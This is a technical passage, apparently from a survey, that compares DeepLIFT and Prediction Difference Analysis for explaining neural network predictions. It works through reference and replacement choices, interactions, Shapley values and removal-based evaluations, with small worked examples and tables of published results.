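6. Where the true location of the evidence is known for some test inputs, use those inputs to compare the sizes, and choose the size before looking at the inputs to be explained.

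Anyone publishing a map should report the window size, the stride and the network's input size, since a 10-pixel window covers a much larger part of a small image than of a large one. They should also report how the software combined overlapping windows and treated the edges, how many samples it drew and, for conditional sampling, the size $l$ of the surrounding patch. The colour scale should give actual scores. If each map is scaled to its own maximum, one with tiny scores can look as strong as one in which a window changes the prediction completely. Maps at half and twice the chosen window size, on the same colour scale, would show how much the result depends on the window size.

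## What should stand in for a missing feature?

An attribution score measures a difference, so it needs a value to compare the feature's actual value with. DeepLIFT takes this value from the reference input, while occlusion and Prediction Difference Analysis use whatever replaces the removed part of the input. In a linear model, the methods give the same scores if they use the same comparison value.

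Take $f(x_1, x_2) = 2x_1 + x_2$ at the input (0, 1), where the output is 1. DeepLIFT multiplies each weight by the feature's difference-from-reference:

| Reference input | Reference output | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 2 | −2 | 1 | −1 |

Occlusion gives the same scores for the same values. Replacing $x_1$ with 0 leaves the output unchanged, so the score is 0. Replacing it with 1 raises the output from 1 to 3, so the score is −2. Both scores are correct because each measures the effect of the actual $x_1$ relative to a different replacement value.

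Marginal sampling averages the output over both values of $x_1$ instead of choosing one. If $x_1$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the average output is $(1 + 3)/2 = 2$. Removing $x_1$ therefore gives a score of $1 - 2 = -1$, the average of its two DeepLIFT scores.

Sarpong and Commey write the options in a common notation. If $S$ is the set of features that stay and $\bar S$ the set of missing ones, the output without the missing features can be

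$$f(x_S, x'_{\bar S}), \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big] \qquad \text{or} \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big].$$

A single reference, marginal sampling and conditional sampling are three ways to fill in for a missing feature. Marginal and conditional sampling agree in general only if the features are independent, which neighbouring pixels are not.

### Features that equal their reference

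A DeepLIFT score is a multiplier times a difference-from-reference. If a feature has the same value in the input and the reference, its score is zero, however much the network relies on that feature. Integrated Gradients also gives it a score of zero, because its formula multiplies by the same difference, which *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) calls the Delta. Occlusion gives a black pixel a score of zero if the replacement is also black, because the input doesn't change.

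An explanation that uses a black reference input therefore cannot highlight black pixels. Covert and colleagues found an example in handwritten digits, where the gap at the top of a 4 distinguishes it from a 9. Most of the 25 explanation methods they tried highlighted the gap, but the methods that replaced missing pixels with zeros could not, because its pixels were already zero.

Which pixels disappear also depends on how the software prepares the image. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2019) uses networks for photographs in which a value of zero stands for the average colour of the training images, which is grey. In these networks, a reference of all zeros would hide grey pixels and leave black ones visible.

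The opposite error is also possible, since a variable may look important only because its value is far from the reference. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) warns of this in a study of the Lorenz-63 system, a simplified model of convection with three variables. It also tries taking the missing values from real states of the system close to the one under study. The scores then help to explain why the output differs from that of similar states, rather than from that of one fixed state.

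### References for digits, DNA and brain signals

Shrikumar and colleagues recommend that users ask "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" and answer from knowledge of the subject. For handwritten digits, they used an all-zero image because the background is black. The scores then show what the ink contributes, which is sensible to measure as long as the blank areas don't matter.

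For DNA, "Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences" sets every position of the reference to the expected frequencies of the four letters, which are 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3 for A, C, G and T. An A in the input has the values 1, 0, 0 and 0, so its differences from the reference are 0.7, −0.2, −0.2 and −0.3. Every letter differs from this reference, so none automatically gets a score of zero.

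The neuron from the earlier DNA example, with weights of 5, 5, 5 and 7, has a reference activation of 5.6. If a user adds the scores of all four inputs at a position, an A contributes −0.6 and a T contributes 1.4. If the user keeps only the score of the A input, the A contributes $0.7 \times 5 = 3.5$ and wrongly seems to raise the activation.

No real sequence has a position that is 30% A. As an alternative, Shrikumar and colleagues shuffle the letters of the original sequence several times, use each result as a reference and average the scores, so every position in a reference holds a single letter. If A makes up 30% of the sequence, a position that held an A will get an A again in about three shuffles in ten and score zero, which is one reason to use several.

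Shuffling a sequence keeps the proportions of its letters but destroys their order, so it suits a search for short patterns. It would be a poor choice for a network that responds only to the proportion of G and C, because the network would give every shuffled sequence the same output as the original, and the scores would add up to zero.

The same choice arises with recordings of brain activity. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) uses Integrated Gradients with two references to explain a network that detects depression. One reference is all zeros, which represents the absence of signal. The other is random noise with the same mean and variance as the training data, which keeps the general level of the signal but removes its patterns over time.

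### Averaging over many references

DeepSHAP extends this averaging to any set of references. It computes DeepLIFT scores against each reference input and takes the mean. Koenen and Wright give its form of completeness:

$$\sum_i R_i = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[f(x')\big].$$

The scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction for the references. They also approximate Shapley values.

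Koenen and Wright illustrate DeepSHAP with a network that predicts how many bicycles people will rent in a day. The network predicted 2,994 rentals for a day at 8.18 °C. The scores added up to −1,416, so the average prediction for the references was 4,410. The average temperature in the data was 15.28 °C, and the cold was an influential factor. Temperature would have scored zero against a single reference day that was equally cold.

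The method needs a set of references that represents the comparison well, and it takes longer than DeepLIFT. Koenen and Wright's software uses at most 100 references by default, so it computes up to 100 sets of DeepLIFT scores for every input.

Averaging scores over several references can still hide a feature. In the model $2x_1 + x_2$, suppose $x_1$ is 0.5 and its two reference values are 0 and 1. Its scores are 1 and −1, which average to zero. In a linear model, a feature at the average of its reference values always gets an average score of zero, just as a black pixel scores zero against a black reference. The spread of the individual scores would reveal the feature.

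Integrated Gradients has a similar extension called Expected Gradients. *FRInGe* (2026), which reviews such remedies, cites particle physics work in which averaging over references drawn from background events gave more meaningful scores than a zero reference.

### Changing only the reference

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) measured how much the reference matters on 500 ImageNet photographs, using the image classifier ResNet-18. It compared ordinary Integrated Gradients with two variants, Guided Integrated Gradients and its own spectral version, which follow other paths from reference to input. It scored each method by DiffID, the insertion test result minus the deletion test result, so higher is better.

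| Method | Zero reference | Average colour | Blurred copy of the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral Integrated Gradients | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

Replacing the zero reference with a blurred copy nearly doubled Integrated Gradients' result. With the zero reference, it did less than half as well as the spectral version. With the blurred one, it was only 0.01 behind the spectral version and did better than the guided version. Each method also did best with a different reference. The results of a comparison that uses only one reference may therefore depend as much on the reference as on the methods.

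The experiment didn't include DeepLIFT. DeepLIFT also multiplies by the difference-from-reference, so there is no reason to expect it to avoid the effect, but the effect could be larger or smaller.

A high score on this test doesn't mean a reference is neutral either. When Agarwal and Nguyen blurred the whole of 2,000 photographs, their classifiers still gave the correct class an average probability of 0.32, compared with 0.001 for guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. If a blurred reference already supports the class, the attribution scores reflect only what the sharp details add.

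A plain or noisy image can also fail to be neutral. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) gave networks images made up only of replacement values. For most kinds of replacement, the network confidently predicted some class. DeepLIFT users can check for this easily, because the method already computes the network's output on the reference input.

### Grey patches and generated content

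*Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) sorts removal methods by how they remove features, which output they explain and how they summarise the results. Occlusion and PredDiff, the later version of Prediction Difference Analysis, differ only in how they remove features. Occlusion replaces them with zeros, while PredDiff samples replacement values that fit the surrounding features.

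A generative model can produce such values for much larger gaps than the normal distribution that Zintgraf and colleagues fitted to small patches. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018) argued for this approach in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* because blur and noise produce images far from the training data and ignore how the parts of an image relate.

Agarwal and Nguyen cut the birds out of 1,000 photographs, filled each hole in four ways and gave the results to the classifier Inception-v3. One method used content generated by DeepFill-v1, a network trained to complete images.

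| Content of the hole | Images still classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Original bird | 92.3% |
| Blurred bird | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Generated background | 8.9% |
| Random noise | 4.4% |

Grey leaves the bird's outline visible, which may explain why the classifier still recognised some of the birds. Noise lowered the accuracy most, but this doesn't make it the best replacement. A classifier can fail because the evidence is gone or because the image is too strange for it to use the evidence that remains, and accuracy alone doesn't separate the two causes.

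They then took ordinary occlusion and changed only the contents of the window. Over 1,000 images, a window 53 pixels wide placed outside the box around the main object changed the class probability by an average of 0.09 when filled with grey and 0.04 when filled with generated content. Some of this change may reflect real evidence in the background, but the extra 0.05 comes from the grey patch itself.

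The maps improved slightly. With windows of 29 pixels, the error in locating the main object fell from 41.9% to 39.0%, which is still poor, since a box around the whole image gives about 39%. On the deletion test, where lower is better, generated content improved the score from 0.200 to 0.177 on ImageNet and from 0.256 to 0.194 on Places365, a collection of scenes. Random maps scored 0.215 on Places365, so the grey window did worse than chance there, even though the test fills pixels with grey, which should have helped it.

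Generated content also made the maps more consistent across window sizes on two of three similarity measures. The two versions were about equal on the third, rank correlation.

Generators can also fail. When Agarwal and Nguyen kept only the bird and used DeepFill-v1 to fill in the background, it produced feathers and beaks. The generator had learned to fill holes using the surrounding scene, and almost none of the scene was left. They suspect this is why Chang and colleagues' method, which used the same generator in this way, gave weaker results.

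### The dispute over unrealistic inputs

Those who favour realistic replacements argue that a network's output means little on inputs unlike any in its training data. Agarwal and Nguyen found evidence for this in the images that LIME creates by greying out random segments. For about a fifth of 100,000 such images, made from 200 photographs, the network's top prediction was "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" or "hen-of-the-wood" (a mushroom). In a photograph of a freight car, greying out parts of the background lowered the probability of the correct class from 0.832 to 0.003, although the car was still visible. A score based on that drop would attribute to the background an effect that the grey probably caused.

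Covert and colleagues add an argument from psychology. When people imagine how an event could have turned out differently, they tend to replace its surprising parts with more likely ones. Conditional sampling similarly weights each alternative by how well it fits the rest of the input.

The objection to realistic replacements is that they can hide features the network uses. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal in the data, each 0 or 1 with equal chance, and the input is (1, 1). The models $2x_1 + x_2$ and $3x_2$ give the same output on every input that occurs, but only the first uses $x_1$. The table shows the scores from removing one feature at a time.

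| Model | Sampling | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2x_1 + x_2$ | Marginal | 1 | 0.5 |
| $3x_2$ | Marginal | 0 | 1.5 |
| $2x_1 + x_2$ | Conditional | 0 | 0 |
| $3x_2$ | Conditional | 0 | 0 |

Conditional sampling can't distinguish the models because it only uses inputs on which they agree. To distinguish them, marginal sampling has to run them on (0, 1) and (1, 0), which never occur. An engineer who wants to know what will happen if the sensor for $x_1$ breaks needs the marginal scores. But if the two features are always equal in use, the difference between the models doesn't affect any prediction.

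Supporters of conditional removal reply that a trained network isn't a simple formula. Training does little to constrain its behaviour at (0, 1), so a large change there may be an accident. Covert and colleagues prefer conditional removal but accept that other kinds may be better for users who want to know how a model calculates its predictions.

Generated content can hide evidence in the same way. A grey window over part of the freight car lowered the probability of its class from 0.832 to 0.391. When the generator filled the window instead, it completed the car, and the probability fell less. The low score reflects how predictable this part is from the rest of the picture, but it doesn't show that the network ignored the part.

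Covert and colleagues' experiments on handwritten digits show how much this redundancy matters. They approximated conditional sampling with a second network, trained to match the original one when pixels are missing. To test each explanation, they removed the highest-scoring pixels first and measured the average error of a separate network that could handle missing pixels. A higher error means the explanation had found more informative pixels. The table compares scores from removing one pixel at a time with Shapley values, which are calculated by also removing pixels in groups.

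| Replacement | One pixel at a time | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.449 | 0.690 |
| Marginal sampling | 1.054 | 1.781 |
| Conditional sampling (approximate) | 0.300 | 3.728 |

Conditional sampling did worst when the method removed single pixels and best by a wide margin when it removed groups. The network that measured the error also approximates conditional sampling, so the test should have favoured conditional sampling in both cases. In the reverse test, which removes the lowest-scoring pixels first, conditional sampling did slightly better than zeros even for single pixels. Its scores thus seem more useful for finding pixels that don't matter than for ranking those that do.

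These results support Zintgraf and colleagues' decision to combine conditional sampling with windows.

Better generative models may not settle the dispute. Picard and colleagues measured how much information various replacements removed and how far they moved images from the training data in the network's internal representation. Replacements that removed more information also moved images further from the data, and this trade-off held for a generative model too. The researchers propose optimising an artificial image for each network so that the features in the network's second-to-last layer are zero. They designed this image for testing attribution methods, but it could also serve as a reference input for DeepLIFT.

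DeepLIFT avoids part of the problem because it runs the network only on the original input and the reference, never on a mixture of the two. If the reference is a real photograph, both inputs are realistic, but an all-black reference may be as unlike the training images as an image with a grey patch.

### Comparing several references

The right replacement depends on the subject matter as well as the method. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* points out that a black or single-coloured patch on a microscope slide creates a non-tissue area, which distorts the scores. For DeepLIFT, Shrikumar and colleagues suggest that computing the scores against several reference inputs may sometimes be best.

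In the model at the start of this section, $x_1$ scored 0 with one reference and −2 with the other. From these scores, a user could conclude that the value of $x_1$ did not raise the output compared with either reference, but could not tell how much it lowered the output. The score of $x_2$ was 1 in both cases only because both references set $x_2$ to 0, and a reference of (0, 1) would have changed the score to 0. Agreement between references is informative about a feature only if they give that feature different values.

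## Why do the two methods give different scores for the same prediction?

DeepLIFT and Prediction Difference Analysis can disagree even when both compare each feature with the same reference value. A network's response to a feature usually varies with the feature's value, and the two methods measure or average this response differently. A network may also respond to several features jointly, and the methods divide the joint effect differently.

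### One chain rule with different slopes

A change in a feature can reach the output of a network along many paths, each of which passes through a series of weights and nonlinearities. The ordinary derivative multiplies the weights and the slopes $f'(z)$ along each path and then adds up the products. Ancona and colleagues keep this formula but let another number, $g(z)$, take the place of each slope:

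$$\frac{\partial^g S_c}{\partial x_i} = \sum_{p \in P_{ic}} \Big(\prod w_p \, \prod g(z)_p\Big).$$

Here $P_{ic}$ is the set of all paths from feature $i$ to output $c$. With this modified chain rule, they can write several methods in the same form:

| Method | Slope at each nonlinearity | Factor in front |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | $f'(z)$ | $x_i$ |
| LRP, basic rule | $f(z)/z$ | $x_i$ |
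| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | $\dfrac{f(z)-f(z^0)}{z-z^0}$ | $x_i - x_i'$ |
| Integrated Gradients | $f'(z)$, with the whole derivative averaged along a straight line | $x_i - x_i'$ |

DeepLIFT's ratio is the average slope of $f$ between $z^0$ and $z$. LRP divides the output $f(z)$ among the inputs in proportion to their shares $w_i x_i$ of $z$, so input $i$ receives $w_i x_i\, f(z)/z$. Here too the weight is multiplied by a modified slope, $f(z)/z$.

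Occlusion doesn't use the modified chain rule, but Ancona and colleagues show that it also involves an average slope. If the replacement value is zero, the score of a single feature is

$$S_c(x) - S_c(x_{[x_i = 0]}) = x_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}\big(x_{[x_i = \alpha x_i]}\big)\, d\alpha,$$

where the square brackets mean that only $x_i$ changes. Occlusion thus averages the slope while one feature moves and all the others stay at their actual values. In Integrated Gradients, all the features move together.

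### When the methods agree

In a linear model, each feature's slope is constant, so all of these methods, including single-feature occlusion, give the same scores if they use the same reference. Gradient × input and LRP always use a reference of zero.

Ancona and colleagues prove that, except in linear models, the methods they compare can't all have Sensitivity-n for every n. Sensitivity-n means that the scores of any n features add up to the change in the output when those n features are removed together. Single-feature occlusion also has this property in some curved models. For $x_1^2 + x_2^2$ at (1, 1), occlusion and Integrated Gradients both give scores of 1 and 1, and removing both features lowers the output by 2. Only gradient × input fails, with scores of 2 and 2. Occlusion therefore doesn't differ from methods that average the slope just because the output is curved in a single feature,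 but it does when the effect of one feature depends on another.

Some methods also agree in nonlinear networks. For a ReLU, the ratio $f(z)/z$ is 1 if $z$ is positive and 0 if it is negative, which is also its derivative, so LRP's basic rule equals gradient × input in any network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs. If the network also has no biases and the reference is zero, every $z^0$ is zero, and the Rescale rule gives the same scores. Integrated Gradients does too, because shrinking the input towards zero shrinks every $z$ by the same factor without changing its sign, so the gradient stays constant along the line from the input to the reference.

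LRP can behave very differently with other nonlinearities. The sigmoid's output is about 0.5025 at $z = 0.01$, so LRP's ratio of output to input is about 50, although the sigmoid's slope there is only 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP's scores became concentrated on a few features in networks with sigmoids. DeepLIFT avoids the problem by subtracting the output at the reference. With $z^0 = 0$, its ratio is $(0.5025 - 0.5)/0.01 = 0.25$.

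### DeepLIFT as an approximation of Integrated Gradients

If a network has only one layer of nonlinearities, the Rescale rule and Integrated Gradients give exactly the same scores. As the network's input moves along the straight line from the reference, the input $z$ to each nonlinearity changes at a constant rate, so the nonlinearity's average slope along the line equals the Rescale ratio.

With more layers, the agreement is only approximate, because the average of a product usually differs from the product of the averages. Take the network

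$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) + x_2 - 1\big)$$

with the reference (0, 0) and the input (2, 1), which raises the output from 0 to 1. The value entering each ReLU goes from −1 to 1, so both Rescale slopes are one half. The scores are $2 \times \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac12$ for $x_1$ and $1 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac12$ for $x_2$. On the straight line, however, the outer ReLU is active only for the last third, and the inner one is active throughout that third. Both derivatives are therefore 1 for a third of the line and 0 for the rest, and Integrated Gradients gives $\tfrac23$ and $\tfrac13$.

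Another network computes the same output for every input:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - 1) + \mathrm{ReLU}\big(x_1 + x_2 - 2 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - 1)\big).$$

Here $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - 1)$ is 0 on both the reference and the actual input, so its Rescale slope is 0. The value entering the other ReLU rises from −2 to 1 and its output rises from 0 to 1, so its slope is one third. The Rescale scores are now $\tfrac23$ and $\tfrac13$. DeepLIFT can therefore give different scores for the same prediction depending on how a network is built, whereas Integrated Gradients and occlusion scores depend only on the function the network computes. This example contradicts Sarpong and Commey, who list the Rescale rule among the methods that give equal scores to networks computing the same function.

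Sarpong and Commey also credit Ancona and colleagues with proving that the Rescale rule and Integrated Gradients coincide as the distance between the input and the reference shrinks to zero. Ancona and colleagues only note that the chain rule does not hold for average slopes in general and, based on experiments, call DeepLIFT a good approximation of Integrated Gradients. The limit is also less informative than it seems, because any smooth function is almost linear over a very short distance, so single-feature occlusion would agree as well. Hoarau and colleagues similarly describe DeepLIFT's multiplier as an approximation of the derivative when the reference is close to the input, but an all-black reference is usually far from a photograph.

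### Two small networks

The table compares the methods on the two networks from the earlier sections. The reference is (0, 0), and occlusion also replaces features with 0. Single-feature occlusion is a simplified form of Prediction Difference Analysis. It replaces one feature at a time with a fixed value and uses the plain output instead of the log odds.

| Method | $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - i_1 - i_2)$ at (1, 1) | Sum | $\min(i_1, i_2)$ at (3, 2) | Sum |
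|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 2 | 2 |
| LRP, basic rule | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 2 | 2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0, 2 | 2 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0, 2 | 2 |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 1, 1 | 2 |
| Shapley value | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 1, 1 | 2 |
| Single-feature occlusion | 0, 0 | 0 | 2, 2 | 4 |
| Occluding both together | 1 for the pair | 1 | 2 for the pair | 2 |

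The output rises by 1 in the saturated network and by 2 in the minimum network. The saturated network has a bias inside its ReLU, which is why gradient × input differs from DeepLIFT there. The minimum network, $i_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(i_1 - i_2)$, has no biases, so the first four methods must agree.

Single-feature occlusion gives scores whose total is too low in the saturated network, where either input alone is enough to produce the full output. In the minimum network, both inputs are necessary, so each gets credit for the whole output and the total is too high.

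### Dividing an interaction

An interaction is the part of the output that depends on several features jointly. With two features, the change in the output consists of an effect that each feature has alone and an interaction $J$:

$$\psi_1 = f(x_1, x_2') - f(x_1', x_2'), \qquad \psi_2 = f(x_1', x_2) - f(x_1', x_2'),$$

$$J = f(x_1, x_2) - f(x_1', x_2') - \psi_1 - \psi_2.$$

In the saturated network, each input alone raises the output to 1, so $\psi_1 = \psi_2 = 1$. Both together also raise it only to 1, so $J$ is −1. In the minimum network, neither input has an effect alone, and $J$ is 2. Here, $J$ is negative when either feature can replace the other and positive when the features must be present together to have their full effect. PredDiff's interaction measure has the opposite sign for two features, because it starts from the full input and removes features.

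These numbers explain the scores from occlusion and Shapley values:

| Method | Score | Saturated network | Minimum network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-feature occlusion | $\psi_i + J$ | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 + 2 = 2 |
| Shapley value | $\psi_i + J/2$ | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Window over both features | $\psi_1 + \psi_2 + J$ | 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 | 0 + 0 + 2 = 2 |

Single-feature occlusion counts the interaction once for each feature, so the total is wrong by $J$. The Shapley value averages a feature's effect when it is added first, $\psi_i$, and when it is added last, $\psi_i + J$, so each feature gets half of the interaction.

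With more than two features, every group $S$ can have an interaction of its own. In *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, Deng, Zou and colleagues measure it with the Harsanyi dividend, a quantity from game theory:

$$J(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|} f(x_T),$$

where $f(x_T)$ is the output when only the features in $T$ keep their actual values. The change in the output is the sum of all the individual effects and all the interactions.

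Their example is a network that recognises a study room from three objects, each present (1) or absent (0):

$$f = 3\,x_{\text{book}} + 2\,x_{\text{desk}}\,x_{\text{lamp}}\,x_{\text{book}}.$$

If all three are present, the output is 5. The Shapley value splits the interaction of 2 equally among them, so the book scores $3\tfrac23$ and the desk and lamp score $\tfrac23$ each. Single-feature occlusion gives the book 5 and the other two 2 each. These scores add up to 9 because occlusion counts the interaction three times.

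A window's score counts each interaction involving any of its features once. A window over the desk and lamp scores 2, although their separate scores add up to 4. A window over the desk and book scores 5, and if the method assigns this score to every feature in the window, the desk receives credit for the 3 that the book contributes alone. Larger windows therefore reduce double counting within them, but they also credit some features with the effects of others. An interaction between features in different windows is still counted in each window's score.

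### Moving the features together or one at a time

The interaction in the minimum network is 2, and Integrated Gradients gives all of it to $i_2$. On the straight line from (0, 0) to (3, 2), $i_2$ is the smaller input, so the minimum rises only because $i_2$ does.

The Shapley value instead averages each input's score over the orders in which the inputs can rise one at a time. If $i_1$ rises first, the minimum stays at 0 until $i_2$ rises, so $i_2$ gets a score of 2. In the opposite order, $i_1$ gets the 2, so each input averages 1. Single-feature occlusion uses only the final step of each order, so it gives both inputs a score of 2.

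Sarpong and Commey describe occlusion as a Shapley estimate based on a single group of features, the one that contains every feature that isn't occluded. They add that the estimate is unbiased if the occluded features are independent of the rest. But independence isn't enough. In the minimum network, occlusion gives 2 where the Shapley value is 1, even if $i_1$ and $i_2$ are independent in the data, because the two features interact in the network.

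Sarpong and Commey argue that when two methods disagree, asking which one is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. This fairly describes the choice between (0, 2) and (1, 1), since both add up to 2. It's less convincing for (2, 2), where the scores are correct but measure something other than shares of a total. Each 2 is the actual drop in the output when one input goes to 0.

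### Fourteen methods in one system

Deng and colleagues extend this reasoning to fourteen methods. They expand the network's output around the reference as a Taylor series, a sum of products of the features' differences from the reference. With a reference of zero, a typical term is $x_1^2 x_2$. Terms with a single feature make up that feature's individual effect, and terms with several features make up their interactions. Each method then amounts to a set of weights for sharing out these terms. Their theorems give the following weights:

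| Method | What a feature receives from an interaction it takes part in | Shares of $x_1^2 x_2$ for $x_1$ and $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | Nothing | 0, 0 |
| Single-feature occlusion | All of it | 1, 1 |
| Prediction Difference Analysis | All of it, averaged over replacement values | 1, 1 |
| Integrated Gradients and Rescale | A share proportional to the feature's exponent | ⅔, ⅓ |
| Shapley value | An equal share | ½, ½ |

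For RevealCancel, the weights depend on the signs of the contributions. If an interaction involves both positive and negative contributions to a neuron, each side receives half of it. Features on the same side divide that side's share in proportion to their exponents, as in Rescale. RevealCancel therefore matches the Shapley value in the minimum network, where each side has one feature, but not always in other networks. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 2)$ at (2, 1), both contributions are positive, and RevealCancel gives $\tfrac23$ and $\tfrac13$. The Shapley values are one half each, because neither feature can activate the neuron alone.

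The entry for gradient × input needs a qualification because Deng and colleagues equate the method with the first-order term of the series, but they take the gradient at the actual input, while the series uses derivatives at the reference. With a reference of zero, the first-order term for $x_1^2$ at $x_1 = 1$ is 0, but gradient × input gives 2. For $x_1^2 x_2$ at (1, 1), the first-order terms are both 0, but gradient × input gives 2 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$.

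From the weights, Deng and colleagues derive three principles for a faithful method:

1. Low approximation error: the scores should account for almost all the terms of the series.
2. No unrelated allocation: a feature should receive nothing from a term it doesn't appear in.
3. Complete allocation: the shares of each term should add up to the whole term.

Gradient × input and LRP's basic rule violate the principle of low approximation error, as does Grad-CAM, which weights the neurons of a convolutional layer by average gradients. Patch occlusion and two variants of LRP that treat positive and negative contributions separately violate the principle of no unrelated allocation. Single-feature occlusion, patch occlusion and Prediction Difference Analysis violate the principle of complete allocation because they count interactions repeatedly. Integrated Gradients, Expected Gradients, Shapley values,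 DeepSHAP and both DeepLIFT rules satisfy all three principles.

Deng and colleagues judge Prediction Difference Analysis too leniently in one respect. They analyse a version that removes one feature at a time and measures the plain change in the output, but Zintgraf and colleagues removed whole windows from photographs. By the reasoning that Deng and colleagues apply to patch occlusion, removing windows also assigns credit to unrelated pixels.

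### What the principles leave open

The minimum network tests the favourable verdict on Rescale. The output of 2 comes entirely from an interaction between $i_1$ and $i_2$, yet Rescale gives them scores of 0 and 2. These scores still satisfy the principles of unrelated and complete allocation, because both features belong to the interaction and the scores add up to 2. Scores of 2 and 0, or 100 and −98, would satisfy them equally well, because the principles fix the total without requiring a fair split. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that a method satisfying all three principles isn't necessarily ideal.

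Deng and colleagues' theorem on Rescale relies on a Taylor series, which the minimum doesn't have at (0, 0) because it has a kink there. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a share of zero in this case, though it seems to, because every feature in an interaction has a positive exponent. Deng and colleagues suggest studying ReLU networks through softplus, a smooth function that resembles the ReLU. But the series for the standard softplus, $\ln(1 + e^z)$, converges around 0 only for $z$ between $-\pi$ and $\pi$, and the range is even shorter for sharper versions, which resemble the ReLU more closely.

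The theorem also covers only one layer at a time, treating that layer's neurons as the input features and a single neuron in the next layer as the output. Within that layer, Rescale and Integrated Gradients have identical weights, which is consistent with their exact agreement in networks with one layer of nonlinearities. The weights don't hold for whole networks, since the two methods disagree on the two-layer network above, where Rescale gave one half each and Integrated Gradients gave $\tfrac23$ and $\tfrac13$.

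Deng and colleagues compared the formulas with actual scores for seven methods. The errors were at most 0.16% on a second-order polynomial and at most 2.69% on a small sigmoid network for handwritten digits. They set the reference to the actual input plus random noise and used only first- and second-order terms, so the test gives little evidence about distant references such as a black image. They also left out the backward methods, including DeepLIFT, because the theorems for those methods mainly describe single layers.

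### Features that carry the same information

Two features can duplicate each other, such as a height in inches and the same height in centimetres. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, argue that an explanation should treat such features consistently, and prove that DeepLIFT does not always do so. Their counterexample is the linear model

$$f(x_1, x_2) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2, \qquad w_1 \neq w_2,$$

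with a reference of zero and $x_1 = x_2$. DeepLIFT gives the features scores of $w_1 x_1$ and $w_2 x_2$, which differ even though the features are identical.

The calculation is correct, but the same objection applies to gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and single-feature occlusion, which all give the same scores as DeepLIFT here. Unequal scores may also be what a user wants. For $2x_1 + x_2$ at (1, 1), the scores are 2 and 1, and the output would fall twice as far if $x_1$ alone dropped to 0 as it would if $x_2$ alone did. Someone who only wants to know how much the shared information contributes can add the two scores to get 3, and the sum would be the same if training had produced weights of 1.5 and 1.5.

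The paper's formal axiom also differs from the property that the proof tests, which is that duplicate features get equal scores. The axiom requires that if the two features are merged into one that carries both values, the merged feature's score equals the score that one of the originals had. For $x_1 + x_2$ at (1, 1), DeepLIFT gives each feature a score of 1, but the merged feature has a value of 2 and a score of 2, so equal scores violate the axiom. A complete method could satisfy it here only by giving one feature a score of 2 and its duplicate a score of 0.

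Sengupta and colleagues also tested a real duplicate by copying one sensor channel in human movement data. DeepLIFT gave the original an importance of 0.38 and the copy 0.36, and Integrated Gradients gave them 0.42 and 0.40. They count this sharing as a failure to merge the features, although the scores are almost right by the standard of their proof. The scores may be so close because two identical inputs receive identical weight updates during training, so their weights differ mainly by their random starting values.

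*MCIR* (2026) treats duplicates in the opposite way. It measures how much information a feature adds to a chosen group of related features, across a whole population rather than for one prediction. An exact duplicate of a feature in that group adds nothing, so it scores zero. If each copy belongs to the other's group, both score zero. Prediction Difference Analysis with conditional sampling also gives both copies zero when it removes them one at a time, as in the earlier example of two pixels that always have the same colour.

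## Which scores best predict what happens when features are removed?

Removing a feature with a high attribution score should change the output considerably. Researchers often test attribution methods this way, but the studies in this table don't compare DeepLIFT directly with Prediction Difference Analysis. Where they test a removal method alongside DeepLIFT, it is a simpler one, such as occlusion with a fixed value.

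| Study | Form of DeepLIFT | Removal method | What it compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zintgraf and colleagues | None | Prediction Difference Analysis | Pictures, beside gradient saliency |
| Shrikumar and colleagues | Rescale and RevealCancel | None | Change in the prediction after erasing pixels |
| Ancona and colleagues | Rescale | Single-feature occlusion with zeros | Correlation between scores and output changes |
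| *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods* | DeepSHAP | Occlusion with zeros, and shuffling | Agreement between rankings |
| *Playing the network backward* | DeepLIFT, on convolutional networks | KernelSHAP and LIME | Several tests, including pixel erasure |

The two 2017 papers at the top of the table each mention the other's method but do not run it. Shrikumar and colleagues call Prediction Difference Analysis a "clever strategy" but object that it needs many runs and may underestimate features whose effect has saturated. Zintgraf and colleagues describe the 2016 version of DeepLIFT in one sentence of their literature review.

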